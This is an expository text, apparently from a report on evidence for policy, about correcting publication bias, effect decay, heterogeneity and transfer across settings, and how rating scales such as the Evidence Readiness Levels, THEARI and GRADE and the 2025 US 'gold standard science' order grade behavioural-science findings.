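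A single ratio can't suit every study. In the example with d = 0.2, a significant estimate from 50 people per group needs to be divided by 2.5, while one from 500 per group needs almost no correction. If an effect doesn't exist, halving the published figure still overstates it. In SCORE, the original and replicated effects correlated at only 0.43, so a large original effect didn't guarantee a large replicated one. Discounting is most useful as a quick check. If a policy looks bad at half the published effect, the city can probably drop it without further analysis.

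Bias-adjusted meta-analysis uses more information because it estimates the amount of selection from the studies. It can detect, for instance, a suspicious shortage of results just below the significance threshold. But its result depends on assumptions about unpublished studies. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that a wrong assumption about the extent of the bias will give a wrong estimate.

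*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of correction method matters. It applied many corrections to the same 291 estimates of how much pupils fell behind during the pandemic. The simple average was a loss of 0.13 standard deviations, but the corrected figures ranged from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.02. When there are few studies, even a single method can leave a wide range of plausible effects. DellaVigna and Linos's own correction of the journal trials gave 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.9, so the confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 6.9, which is wide enough for an official to justify almost any letter campaign or none.

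The most reliable correction is to run new large trials in several places, with a preregistered analysis and a commitment to publish whatever the results. Researchers then don't have to use a statistical model to estimate missing results. But such trials are slow and expensive, and the subject may change before they finish, as when a developer replaces an AI model. Even an unbiased estimate can be higher than the effect a national programme would have. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) notes that interventions which succeed in a first trial often have weaker effects in broader populations, which the economist John List calls a "voltage drop".

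These methods work best when used in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. A ministry can first discount the published effect, then commission an adjusted meta-analysis if the policy still looks worthwhile, and pay for new trials if the adjusted estimates would lead to different decisions.

### Effects that fade

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the period when the effect was measured. In the gym megastudy, only about 8% of the four-week programmes, or roughly four, had a significant effect after they ended. One or two would be expected by chance alone.

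Other effects last much longer. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. When the letters stopped after two years, the savings faded by only 10% to 20% a year.

The rate of decay can matter as much as the initial size. If a saving shrinks by 15% each year after the letters stop, the later savings add up to 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times the initial annual saving. If it halves every month, they add up to only one more month's saving at that initial rate. Two programmes with identical results on the last day could therefore differ greatly in value for money.

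Decay in the effect matters a great deal for behaviours that people have to keep up, such as mask-wearing, exercise and handwashing, but hardly at all for a flu vaccination, which can't be undone. If a behaviour has to continue, a trial should measure it for as long as the policy needs it to last. Clicks on the day an email arrives, for example, are a poor guide to whether a student is still enrolled six months later. If the trial is shorter than that, the government should budget for repeating the intervention and check that it still works the second and third time.

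### Whether the decision survives the lower estimate

A measure pays for itself when its effect, multiplied by the value of each extra action, exceeds the cost per person, so the break-even effect is the cost divided by the value. If a letter costs 0.50 and the city values an extra vaccination at 40, the letter must raise the vaccination rate by at least 0.50/40, or 1.25 percentage points. The table compares the estimates for nudges with that threshold, assuming this letter has the average effect.

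| Estimate of the effect | Points added | Cost per extra vaccination | Worth it at 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in journals | 8.7 | 5.75 | Yes |
| The same without the invalid studies | 6.4 | 7.81 | Yes |
| Journals, corrected for selection | 3.2 | 15.63 | Yes |
| Average in government trials | 1.4 | 35.71 | Yes, barely |
| Lower end of the government interval | 0.8 | 62.50 | No |

The letter looks well worth its cost if the city relies on the published average, but only marginal if it uses the best available estimate. If the city valued a vaccination at 100, the break-even effect would be 0.5 points, and the letter would be worth sending at the effect size in every row. No plausible error in the estimate would change that decision. However, the interval in the last row describes the average over many trials, and the effect of one particular letter is more uncertain.

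A reasonable criterion for high-stakes use is therefore that the decision should still be right if the true effect is at the lower end of the corrected estimate's interval. This matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose each person infected in an epidemic infects 1.2 others, and a ministry is considering a mask campaign instead of closing restaurants. If the campaign cuts transmission by 25%, as published studies suggest, each person infects 0.9 others and the epidemic shrinks. If the corrected estimate is 15%, with an interval from 5% to 25%, each person infects 1.02 others and the epidemic grows. At the lower end of the interval, each person infects 1.14 others. The campaign reduces transmission in every case, but the ministry can't rely on it to replace the closures.

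The criterion would be too strict for cheap and reversible measures. A city that uses the lower end for every small decision will reject many letters that would have paid for themselves on average, even though it could stop sending any that didn't work. DellaVigna and Linos note that the marginal cost of the government nudges was typically close to zero, often because the agency was sending a letter anyway. Rewording an existing letter can therefore be worthwhile even when the effect is too small to justify a new campaign. If rewording a letter to 100,000 people costs 2,000 in staff time, an effect of 0.8 percentage points gives 800 extra vaccinations at 2.50 each.

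## Whether the effect transfers to other people, places and outcomes

Even a true and precisely measured finding may not transfer to other people, places or outcomes. A city may know how many vaccinations its reminder letter added last winter but not what the letter would do in the next city, where people may be older or the clinic may close before they finish work. A ministry that sends the letter to the whole country may have to shorten it and change the sender, which could change its effect. And if a study only asked people whether they planned to get vaccinated, the letter it tested may not have added any vaccinations.

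### The range to expect in a new setting

Suppose researchers have tested the letter in several cities. The usual way to describe such a set of results is the random-effects model, which splits the estimate from city i into three parts:

Yᵢ = μ + ηᵢ + εᵢ

Here μ is the average true effect across cities, ηᵢ is the difference between the true effect in city i and that average, and εᵢ is sampling error. The standard deviation of the ηs, written τ, measures heterogeneity. Larger trials reduce sampling error but not τ, which reflects real differences between cities, such as how far people live from a clinic.

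Suppose the average effect is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, and τ is 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 1 to 3 points, so the letter clearly works on average. But an official in a new city needs the prediction interval, which is the range where the true effect in that city is likely to fall. Combining the uncertainty about the average with the variation between cities gives a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.58, so the 95% prediction interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.58, or about −1.1 to 5.1 points. On the same bell-curve approximation, there is a 10% chance that the letter reduces vaccination in the new city, and a 32% chance that it adds less than the 1.25 points required to break even if the city values a vaccination at 40.

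More trials would barely narrow this range, which would still run from −0.9 to 4.9 even if researchers knew the average perfectly. With few trials, the range should be wider because τ is also uncertain. If the figures came from ten cities, the usual correction would give a range from −1.6 to 5.6.

Vivalt, an economist who studies how well the results of development programmes generalise, argues that τ², the variance in true effects across studies, is the right basis for predicting how a similar programme would do elsewhere. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) criticises the many meta-analysts who estimate τ² but still draw their conclusions from the average effect.

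When effects vary this much, a mediocre local study may predict better than excellent studies from elsewhere. Pritchett (2023) argues that which predicts better is an empirical question that study quality alone can't answer. In the example, using the average from other cities gives an expected squared error of 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5. Suppose the new city has only a comparison of residents who happened to receive a letter with residents who didn't, with a bias of 1 point and a standard error of 1. Its expected squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, which is slightly better. With a bias of 2 points, it would be 5, twice the error from using the other cities' average. The city is unlikely to know how large the bias is.

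Using the prediction interval also means assuming that the new city resembles those already studied, but cities that volunteer for trials may have better clinics or keener staff than those that don't.

### Other people

A common worry is that effects found in studies of students will not hold for the general public. This worry is justified for some of the research behind nudges. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, describe replications in nationally representative samples, where many of the effects were substantially stronger among younger, richer and better educated people, who most resemble the students in the original experiments.

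Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, found much less variation between groups of people. They reanalysed projects in which many laboratories had run the same experiment with the same analysis, and calculated H, the factor by which a study's standard error should grow to allow for heterogeneity:

H = √((σ² + τ²)/σ²)

where σ is the standard error from sampling alone. An H of 1 means no heterogeneity, and an H of 2 means that the confidence interval should be twice as wide. Across 70 effects, the median was 1.08, so replacing one laboratory's participants with another's usually made little difference.

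Changing the experimental design made far more difference. In two projects, researchers randomly assigned people from one pool to different designs that tested the same hypothesis. One project, *Competition and moral behavior*, compared 45 designs. The median H for design was 3.36, from 11 estimates. The median when different analysts worked on the same data was 4.08, but from only five estimates. Variation this large weakens the evidence from a single study. If a hypothesis has a 30% prior probability and a study with 90% power finds a significant effect, the probability that the hypothesis is true rises to 88.5% when H is 1. When H is 2, the probability that it holds on average across populations, designs and analyses is only 49.2%.

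H is hard to compare between projects because it depends on their sample sizes as well as on how much the effects vary. A τ of 0.23 gives an H of 1.5 in a study with a standard error of 0.2, but 4.7 if the standard error is 0.05. Where Holzmeister and colleagues could express τ in standardised units, the median was 0.06 between populations and 0.23 between designs. For a finding with an average effect of d = 0.2, a τ of 0.06 means that most true effects lie between about 0.08 and 0.32. With a τ of 0.23, they lie between about −0.25 and 0.65, so some versions of the experiment would show the opposite effect.

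The low figure for populations shouldn't reassure a health minister much. As the paper acknowledges, the laboratories mostly tested students in Western countries, and many of the effects were null, which left little variation to find. In a reply, *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua argue that any such estimate depends on which populations the researchers sampled. Results from twenty groups of students are a good guide to how another group of students will respond, but they are not a good guide to how pensioners will respond.

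If researchers know which groups respond differently, they can adjust for a different mix of people. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists who study causal inference, worked out when this is legitimate. In its simplest form, their transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over the subgroups z

P is a probability in the trial population, and the star marks the target population. do(x) means that somebody sets x, for example by sending everyone the letter, rather than observing who happened to get one. The formula weights the result in each subgroup of the trial by that subgroup's share of the target population, then sums the weighted results.

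Suppose the letter adds 8 points among people near a clinic and 2 points among those an hour away. If the trial had equal numbers of both, its average effect would be 5 points. In a rural region where 20% of people live near a clinic and the rest live an hour away, the formula gives an average effect of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points.

Reweighting is valid only if people in the same subgroup would respond the same way in both populations. The subgroups must therefore capture everything that changes the response and differs between the two. If the trial city had a good bus service and the region has none, the letter may add less than 2 points among people who live far away, and the estimate of 3.2 will be too high. The trial must also have included every subgroup in the target population, because a missing subgroup has no result to reweight. The assumption is hardest to defend when nobody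 knows what has changed, which may be true of an AI model and its successor.

### Other places

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, used results from development programmes to test how well one evaluation predicts another. According to Collins, in *Generalisability*, the data covered 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, from school meals to microfinance. Someone who used one study to predict the direction of the effect in a similar study would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. A naive prediction of the effect's size would be off by about 249%, so a forecast of 2 points would typically miss by about 5.

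Vivalt (2019) presented an earlier version of the analysis in slides for a talk with the same title, with slightly better figures of 67% and 215%. In that version, sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation. Predictions of an effect's direction were right at least 90% of the time for just three combinations of programme and outcome: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, the predictions were barely better than chance.

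A health ministry can't use these figures to predict how well a vaccination letter will transfer, because many of the programmes were medical or financial. The figures do suggest that some kinds of intervention transfer much better than others, and it may be encouraging that simple reminders were among the best. Vivalt also looked for the single study characteristic that best explained the variation within each combination, but this helped only modestly. For conditional cash transfers and enrolment, it reduced τ² only from 0.0010 to 0.0008. For deworming and children's weight, τ² fell by two thirds, but some of that improvement is probably luck, because there were only nine studies and Vivalt could pick whichever characteristic fitted best.

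The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues that effects differ between places because a cause rarely produces its effect alone. It needs supporting conditions, and a trial shows only that the cause worked where those conditions were present. A letter increases vaccinations if people can read it and trust the sender, and if the clinic has vaccine in stock and is open when they can go. If any one of these conditions is missing, the effect may disappear. Randomisation makes the conditions equally common in both groups, so the average difference between the groups doesn't show that the effect depends on them.

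Bryan and colleagues, for example, describe a message that presented voting as a way to be "a voter". It raised turnout in major American elections but had no effect in uncompetitive congressional primaries. They argue that being a voter doesn't feel important in a contest few people care about. People presumably read the message the same way in both kinds of election, but the primaries lacked one of the conditions the message relied on.

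The transport formula can't adjust for a condition that never varied in the trial. If every participating clinic had plenty of vaccine, no subgroup shows what the letter does when there is none. A nurse in the new city could easily point out the shortage. Cartwright's account requires this kind of local knowledge, but it doesn't give a number. The nurse may also know that the region has more people living far from a clinic, but the formula is needed to calculate that this lowers the expected effect from 5 points to 3.2. Cartwright's account also doesn't specify when the list of conditions is complete, so a sceptic can always add another. It makes sense to check the essential conditions first and reweight only if they hold, because a reweighted estimate is useless if the clinics have no vaccine.

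### From the measured outcome to the one that matters

A vaccination campaign succeeds if people get vaccinated, but it is quicker to ask them whether they intend to. IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020) complain in *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* that psychologists seldom link such measures to behaviour. They rely on Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) for this claim.

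Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment, significantly strengthened their intentions, and then measured what they did. Intentions increased by d = 0.66 on average, but behaviour by only d = 0.36. A randomly chosen person from the treatment group will have a stronger intention than one from the control group about 68 times in 100, but will do more of the behaviour only about 60 times in 100.

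The ratio of the effect on behaviour to the effect on intentions varies, so we can't predict every effect on behaviour by multiplying the effect on intentions by 0.36/0.66, or about 55%. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe two later meta-analyses. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, a third as much. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41, or nearly two thirds. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so someone who had seen only the survey answers would have dismissed those treatments.

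Part of the gap may come from how the experiments were chosen. Webb and Sheeran included only those with a significant effect on intentions, which inflates the average effect on intentions, just as selective publication does in journals. They didn't require a significant effect on behaviour, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher than 55%, unless journals had already favoured experiments with significant effects on behaviour.

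Surveys that only correlate intentions with behaviour can make intentions look more influential than they are. Across 465 studies in Conner and Norman's review, the average correlation was 0.42. But people who already exercise tend both to intend to exercise and to do it, so much of this association reflects habit. Among studies that took past behaviour into account, the figure was 0.22. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that how well a variable predicts behaviour doesn't show how much behaviour will change if that variable is changed.

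The size of the gap also depends on who answers the survey. Intentions that hold until the moment of action predict behaviour much better than those that waver, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.27 respectively in one study that Conner and Norman cite. In several other studies they cite, intentions predicted health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder for them to reach. A survey may therefore be most misleading in the poor districts where an epidemic often does the most damage. Longer opening hours might help more there than a more persuasive letter.

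A study that measures behaviour may still not show whether a policy achieves its goal. For example, a campaign that doubles mask purchases achieves little if people don't wear the masks. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, reviewers mark findings down for this kind of indirectness, and the same caution seems right for behavioural research.

### From a trial to full scale

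Expanding a programme usually changes who receives it, who runs it and what they deliver, all at once. Each of these changes can reduce the effect.

An intervention's effect can shrink when the recipients change, as happened with letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The company Opower first tested the letters in 17 field experiments with about 600,000 households, and they cut energy use by 2% on average. That is a useful saving because the letters are cheap, and leading behavioural scientists often cited it as proof that the approach worked in general. When Opower expanded to another 8 million households, the average effect became much smaller. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the drop, because the first estimate came from such large, well-designed experiments.

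According to Bryan and colleagues, the first communities to sign up were unusually environmentally minded and wealthy. Their larger homes offered easy savings, such as turning down the heating in the swimming pool. Later communities were less environmentally minded and had fewer pools. Hunt Allcott, the economist who carried out both evaluations, tried to predict the later results from the early sites using detailed household data, an approach much like the transport formula. His predictions were still too high, so the data had not captured all the relevant differences between the early and later sites.

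The letters still worked, though their effect was smaller. A clearer failure to transfer comes from Kenya, where Tessa Bold and colleagues tested a scheme to hire extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils' test scores improved when an international charity ran the scheme, but not when the government ran it with the same contracts. Vivalt found a similar pattern across her dataset. In the 2019 version, government-run programmes had effects about 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller, and in the published article the difference remains after allowing for sample size. The small effects in the nudge-unit trials are at least consistent with this.

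The treatment may also change when a programme is scaled up. In one American experiment, the tax firm H&R Block used families' tax data to fill in most of the application form for student aid, and college enrolment rose by eight percentage points. A later programme only told people that they could use their tax data to fill in the form and sent them to a website, and it had no detectable effect. A ministry could easily regard these as two versions of the same nudge, and the second is far easier to offer to a whole country.

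Even tiny changes to a method can alter the size of an effect. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes a replication that found an effect of d = 0.17 when the original had found 1.49. Over four more attempts, the replicators removed a few minor differences between their method and the original, and the last attempt found 0.71. A government that shortens a tested letter cannot know beforehand whether it has cut something important.

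An effect can also shrink at scale because something it depends on runs out. If a letter raises the share of people who book an appointment by 5 percentage points, sending it to 1,000 people creates 50 extra appointments. Sending it to 10 million people would create 500,000, but if clinics have room for only 100,000 more, the effect can't exceed one percentage point.

### Whether studies should look for variation

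If effects depend on people and places, researchers could design studies to measure the differences instead of discovering them after a national launch, as Bryan and colleagues urge. In a review of 154 nudge studies that they cite, 98% used whatever participants were convenient, and only 18% reported even minimal information about characteristics that might alter the effect. They argue that this produces a cycle in which an intervention looks promising in a favourable sample, fails in a less favourable one, and is abandoned even though it would have helped some people. They also worry about fairness, because campaigns to increase voter turnout, for instance, have on average worked better for the majority group than for minorities, which widens an existing gap.

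They take the National Study of Learning Mindsets as their model. It tested a short online lesson teaching pupils that intelligence can grow. The researchers drew a random sample of American public high schools and included extra schools where they expected the lesson to have little effect. The lesson raised the grades of lower-achieving pupils, but mainly in schools where other pupils' attitudes supported the message. In Cartwright's terms, the researchers had found a supporting condition, and they had also measured how common it was, which is necessary for using the transport formula.

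Studies like this are expensive. Bryan and colleagues concede that a single experiment on real behaviour in a high-quality sample can easily cost millions of dollars in the United States, and they propose that researchers share permanent panels of schools, patients or employees. The studies also need large samples. Detecting a five-point difference in the effect between two halves of the population takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of five points, because the study has to estimate each half's effect from half the data and then compare the two. Detecting a 2.5-point difference takes sixteen times as many, or about 25,000 per group.

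Studies with too few people tend to find subgroup differences that don't exist. If a letter has the same effect on everybody and an analyst compares that effect across 20 independent characteristics, the chance of at least one significant difference is 64%. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) collects evidence that this happens often. In four large replication projects, about half of average effects replicated, but only one in five claimed differences in effect between groups or conditions did. A review of clinical trials counted 117 subgroup effects reported in abstracts. Other researchers had tried to replicate only five of them, and all five attempts failed.

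In 1957 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach urged psychologists to find out which treatments suit which people. In 1975 he reported that successive studies of the same treatment kept finding different interactions between the treatment and people's characteristics, and he compared the search to a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity".

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Von Hippel and Schuetze accept that real differences matter, but advise looking for one only when there is good reason to expect it and enough data to detect it. The researchers in the schools study largely followed that advice. They named the conditions in advance and had independent statisticians repeat the analysis without knowing which variables were which. The objection is strongest against subgroups found afterwards, especially if the average effect is near zero. Von Hippel and Schuetze note that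 in direct replications in psychology, effects vary most where the average is large and little where it is small. So when a measure has failed overall and its supporters say it works for young men, officials should ask for a new trial with young men before paying for it.

### What to ask before an urgent use

In an emergency there may be no time for a new study of transfer, but officials can still ask these questions within a day or two:

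- Who took part in the studies, and which of the people the policy will affect were missing? If the missing groups are those most at risk, the average effect is a poor guide.
- What did the measure depend on where it worked, and are those things in place here now? The people to ask are those who run the clinics and schools, as well as the researchers.
- Did anybody count the behaviour the policy needs? If the studies recorded only intentions, officials should expect a smaller effect on behaviour and shouldn't assume any particular ratio.
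- Who will deliver the measure, and will they deliver the version that was tested?
- Would the decision still be right at the lower end of the prediction interval, and not only at the lower end of the confidence interval for the average?

If the answer to any of these questions is bad and the measure is irreversible, the government has reason to look for an alternative or to limit the measure to places that resemble the trial. When a measure is cheap and harmless, the government can often introduce it and test whether it works there. For example, a city that can print only 50,000 vaccination letters a week has to make half of its 100,000 residents wait. If it chooses the first half at random and counts vaccinations in both halves before sending the second batch, it will know the letter's effect so far to within about 0.6 percentage points.

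## How rating scales combine these criteria

An official who has checked replication, effect size and transfer may find the evidence strong on some criteria and weak on others. For example, a reminder letter might have increased vaccinations in every trial, but by an uncertain amount and in towns unlike the official's own. Rating scales combine these findings into a single level, which is easier to report to a minister.

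Rating scales combine criteria in two main ways. On a ladder, a finding cannot move up until it passes the next test, however well it did on earlier ones. In a points system, reviewers start from a provisional rating and lower or raise it, so a strength can make up for a weakness. If a letter has succeeded in ten large Canadian trials but has never been tried in Italy, an Italian ministry using a ladder would have to place it below the rung for local testing. With a points system, the ministry might deduct one level out of four and still call the evidence fairly good.

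### NASA's scale and the Evidence Readiness Levels

NASA's Technology Readiness Levels date from the mid-1970s and run from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have reliably observed the basic principles behind a technology. By level 4, they have a prototype to test in conditions like those it will face. At level 6, they test the system in a real environment, and at level 9 it has worked on a mission. The European Commission uses the same scale for technologies unrelated to space.

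IJzerman and colleagues offered their Evidence Readiness Levels as a "very preliminary step" towards something similar for behavioural research. The nine levels are as follows, with invented examples from a city that wants more flu vaccinations:

1. Researchers define the problem together with the people most likely to carry out the solution. Clinic managers might explain that residents remember the vaccination perfectly well but can't get an appointment, so a reminder is the wrong idea.
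2. They consult people in the target setting about how local conditions could change the effect.
3. They review the existing studies systematically, look for publication bias and other distortions, and select findings that might apply.
4. They check that the materials and measures are valid in the target setting. A letter that sounds friendly in one language may sound like an order in another.
5. With local experts, they consider the possible benefits and harms. The letter might jam the clinic's phone lines, for example, so that sick people can't get through.
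6. They estimate the effect in a pilot sample.
7. They test how much the effect varies between samples and settings where little is at stake.
8. They do the same where more is at stake, perhaps among elderly residents during a bad flu season.
9. The government uses the finding in the real target setting or crisis, and researchers go on evaluating it.

Even an excellent review of existing studies can't take a finding past level 3. One reason is that no statistical correction fully removes publication bias, as the competing estimates for nudges show. The more basic reason is that levels 4 to 8 require information about the place where the finding would be used, such as how many phone lines the local clinic has, and studies from elsewhere don't contain it.

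IJzerman and colleagues want scientists to tell policymakers which level their advice has reached. They prefer a number to words such as "may" and "could", which they think people tend to ignore in public discussion. Advice at level 3 or below is an educated guess, but scientists can be confident in advice at level 7 because they have tested and replicated the finding in representative settings.

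By this standard, very little behavioural research is ready for a crisis. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a large international network of laboratories, exists partly to test findings in many countries at once. The authors, three of whom sat on its board, still judged that it would need substantial improvement and investment before it could produce level 7 evidence. They cited genetics as proof that a field can improve. An early study linking one gene to depression used genetic material from 52 patients, and later studies contradicted it. Geneticists then pooled their resources, and some of their samples now exceed a million people.

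The levels don't specify how much evidence is required. A team that tested a letter in two towns and a team that tested one in fifty could both claim level 7. The levels also set no minimum effect size, so a letter that adds a tenth of a percentage point could reach the same level as one that adds ten points. It also isn't clear what happens to a finding that fails. If a pilot shows no effect, researchers know more than they did at level 3, but the finding is less suitable for use.

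The first two levels are awkward for a different reason. They describe how researchers began their work, and many well-tested findings began without any consultation. A strict user would have to send such a finding back to level 1. Forscher and colleagues, three of whom helped write the scale, acknowledge that the steps are not exhaustive and won't fit every branch of psychology. They see the scale mainly as a way to locate gaps between research and application. It suits that purpose better than ranking findings, because a ministry that learns nobody has checked a measure for local harms can check for them next.

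### THEARI

In 2020 Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues, in *Standards for evidence in policy decision-making*, proposed a shorter scale called THEARI, for Theoretical, Empirical, Applicable and Replicable Impact. The authors included NASA's chief scientist and researchers from the World Bank and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each level earns a star:

1. Theoretical: somebody has proposed a plausible explanation but nobody has tested it.
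2. Empirical: valid measurements support the idea, though they may only show a correlation.
3. Applicable: an intervention that uses the idea has worked, preferably in a controlled trial.
4. Replicable: independent repetitions have produced similar results.
5. Impact: the intervention has worked at scale, in several real settings, with consistent effects.

They illustrate this with a campaign for reusable water bottles. A university tells its members that reusable bottles are the standard choice on campus, and students then bring one to class an average of 12 times a semester. This finding reaches level 3. It reaches level 4 when other universities run the same campaign and get averages between 8 and 15.

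THEARI is less strict than the Evidence Readiness Levels. A finding doesn't have to pass through every level in turn, because one that meets a higher level usually meets the lower ones too. Anyone can assign or revise a rating, and journals could print ratings on papers as badges. Its authors advise against ever filling in all five stars, since there should always be room for further research.

The authors deliberately don't say which level is enough for a decision. They warn against absolute thresholds, particularly where a decision is urgent, and admit that the scale makes it hard to compare a large effect backed by little evidence with a small effect backed by plenty. The quality of each study also needs a separate assessment.

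They applied the scale to "behavioural fatigue", the idea that reportedly helped to delay distancing in Britain. They argue that experts would probably have placed it between levels 2 and 3, and that the government would then have seen how weak the evidence was. But level 3 requires an intervention that worked, and fatigue is a prediction about what people do as restrictions continue. THEARI was designed for interventions, so it isn't obvious what evidence would raise a prediction's rating.

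A high rating also does not guarantee the size of an effect. Home energy letters are among the examples given for level 5, but the average effect of Opower's letters shrank when the company expanded.

### GRADE

The best-known points system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which medical reviewers use to rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence for a campaign could be moderate for its effect on people's intentions and very low for its effect on infections.

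The starting point is the study design. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias, such as participants dropping out of one group more than the other
- inconsistency, when trials disagree by more than chance would explain
- indirectness, when the people, treatment or outcome differ from those in the decision
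- imprecision, when the confidence interval includes effects that would lead to different decisions
- publication bias.

Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for each problem, or by two if the problem is very serious. They can raise the rating of observational studies, mainly when the effect is very large, when larger doses have larger effects, or when the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

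For example, twelve randomised trials of a vaccination letter would start with a high rating. If the true effect varies from slightly harmful to very helpful, reviewers would probably deduct a level for inconsistency. If most of the trials took place in countries with different health systems, they might deduct another for indirectness. The rating would then be low, which means the real effect may be substantially different from the estimate. Another reviewer might consider the health systems similar enough and leave the rating at moderate.

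Governments often can't randomise society-wide measures such as closing schools, or many of the measures that matter most in an emergency, so evidence about them usually starts with a "low" rating under GRADE. Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues also object that a review can't repair errors in the studies it includes. Reviewers using GRADE can mark poor studies down, but only if they can see the fault.

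GRADE's best feature for policymakers is that it separates rating the evidence from deciding what to do. Once reviewers have rated the evidence, a panel considers the size of the benefits and harms, how much people value them, the measure's cost and fairness, and whether people will accept it and can carry it out. The panel then makes a strong or a conditional recommendation. It can occasionally make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for instance when people may die without treatment. Separating the two steps is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted between scientists and decision-makers.

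Core GRADE, a simplified version published in 2025, makes one part of this more explicit. Reviewers first choose whether to rate their certainty that an effect exists at all or that it is large enough to matter. If the city needs a letter to add two percentage points to break even, a letter that certainly adds one would get a good rating on the first question and a poor one on the second.

### Standards in prevention and education

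Researchers who develop programmes to prevent drug use, violence and similar problems have long had their own standards. IJzerman and colleagues considered the Society for Prevention Research's standards the closest to what they had in mind. These standards distinguish a programme's efficacy under favourable conditions from its effectiveness under ordinary ones, and treat readiness for scaling up as a further stage. The Kenyan teacher scheme would have met the standard for efficacy but not the one for effectiveness, because it worked when a charity ran it but failed when the government did.

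Education is unusual because American law defines the ratings. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sets four tiers of evidence. A programme has strong evidence if at least one well-designed experiment found a statistically significant improvement in a relevant outcome. It has moderate evidence if the finding came from a quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without assigning people at random. It has promising evidence if the finding came from a correlational study that adjusted for differences between the groups. The lowest tier requires only a good rationale and continuing efforts to study the effects. Some federal money for struggling schools is available only for programmes in the top three tiers.

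The law therefore lets a district describe a programme as having strong evidence after one successful experiment. Official guidance adds conditions for the higher tiers, such as a large sample from several sites, but the law itself requires neither replication nor a minimum effect. When SCORE's teams retested published findings, only about half replicated. Findings in the top tier may replicate more often because they must come from experiments, but "strong" still seems to overstate the evidence from a single result.

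Many other standards exist, and they often address different questions for different audiences, according to a review by the British innovation foundation Nesta, described in its *Standards of evidence in UK social policy*. *Evidence standards*, a guide from the British charity consultancy NPC, reports that most of them place randomised trials, or reviews of such trials, near the top. A review of trials reaches only level 3 of the Evidence Readiness Levels, because those levels concern whether a measure is fit for use in one particular place, while the hierarchies concern whether it caused an effect somewhere. Reviews of trials also vary in quality, and the OECD argues that they need standards of their own.

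### The American order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made criteria like these a condition for using science throughout the federal government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), explicitly includes the behavioural and social sciences. It lists nine properties that science should have, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about uncertainty, unbiased peer review and acceptance of negative results.

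The order requires officials to use a "weight of scientific evidence" approach, judging each piece of information by its quality and relevance before combining it with the rest. They must consider at least the study's design, its fitness for purpose, its replicability, its peer review, and the transparency and reliability of its data. The order sets no levels or pass mark, and it does not require agencies to discard a finding because nobody has replicated it.

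The guidance that followed in June, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025), is more demanding. OSTP calls a study "replicable" if it gives the same result with the same methods and conditions. It calls a hypothesis "reproducible" only if independent researchers have consistently confirmed or refuted it by several different methods. This second standard is much harder to meet than SCORE's reproducibility checks, which used only the original data. Few behavioural findings would meet it, because results vary so much between experimental designs.

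Agencies had until 22 August 2025 to submit their plans. *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* (Daniel, 2025) reports that the plans from NASA, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and others mostly continued or expanded existing policies. The National Science Foundation wrote that scientists would need "cultural change" before they fully accepted null results. The National Institutes of Health newly emphasized academic freedom and was considering whether to stop approving the scientific content of its researchers' papers. OSTP required annual reports starting in September 2026.

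Critics object mainly to who applies the nine properties. Under the order, a senior appointee in each agency oversees the handling of alleged violations, and this internal process is normally the only way to pursue one. The president or his administration chose most of these appointees. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Daniel that the guidance did not emphasise protection from political influence, the original purpose of scientific integrity policies. Maryam Zaringhalam of the Center for Open Science said the Department of Energy had broken the administration's own rules by commissioning a report that played down the effects of greenhouse gases and did not go through the usual peer review.

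By April 2026 critics had a more specific complaint. They said in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026) that officials invoked the standard when it suited the result they wanted. Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from a senior post at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, pointed to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s changes to the vaccine advisory committee, which had long followed a set framework for turning evidence into recommendations.

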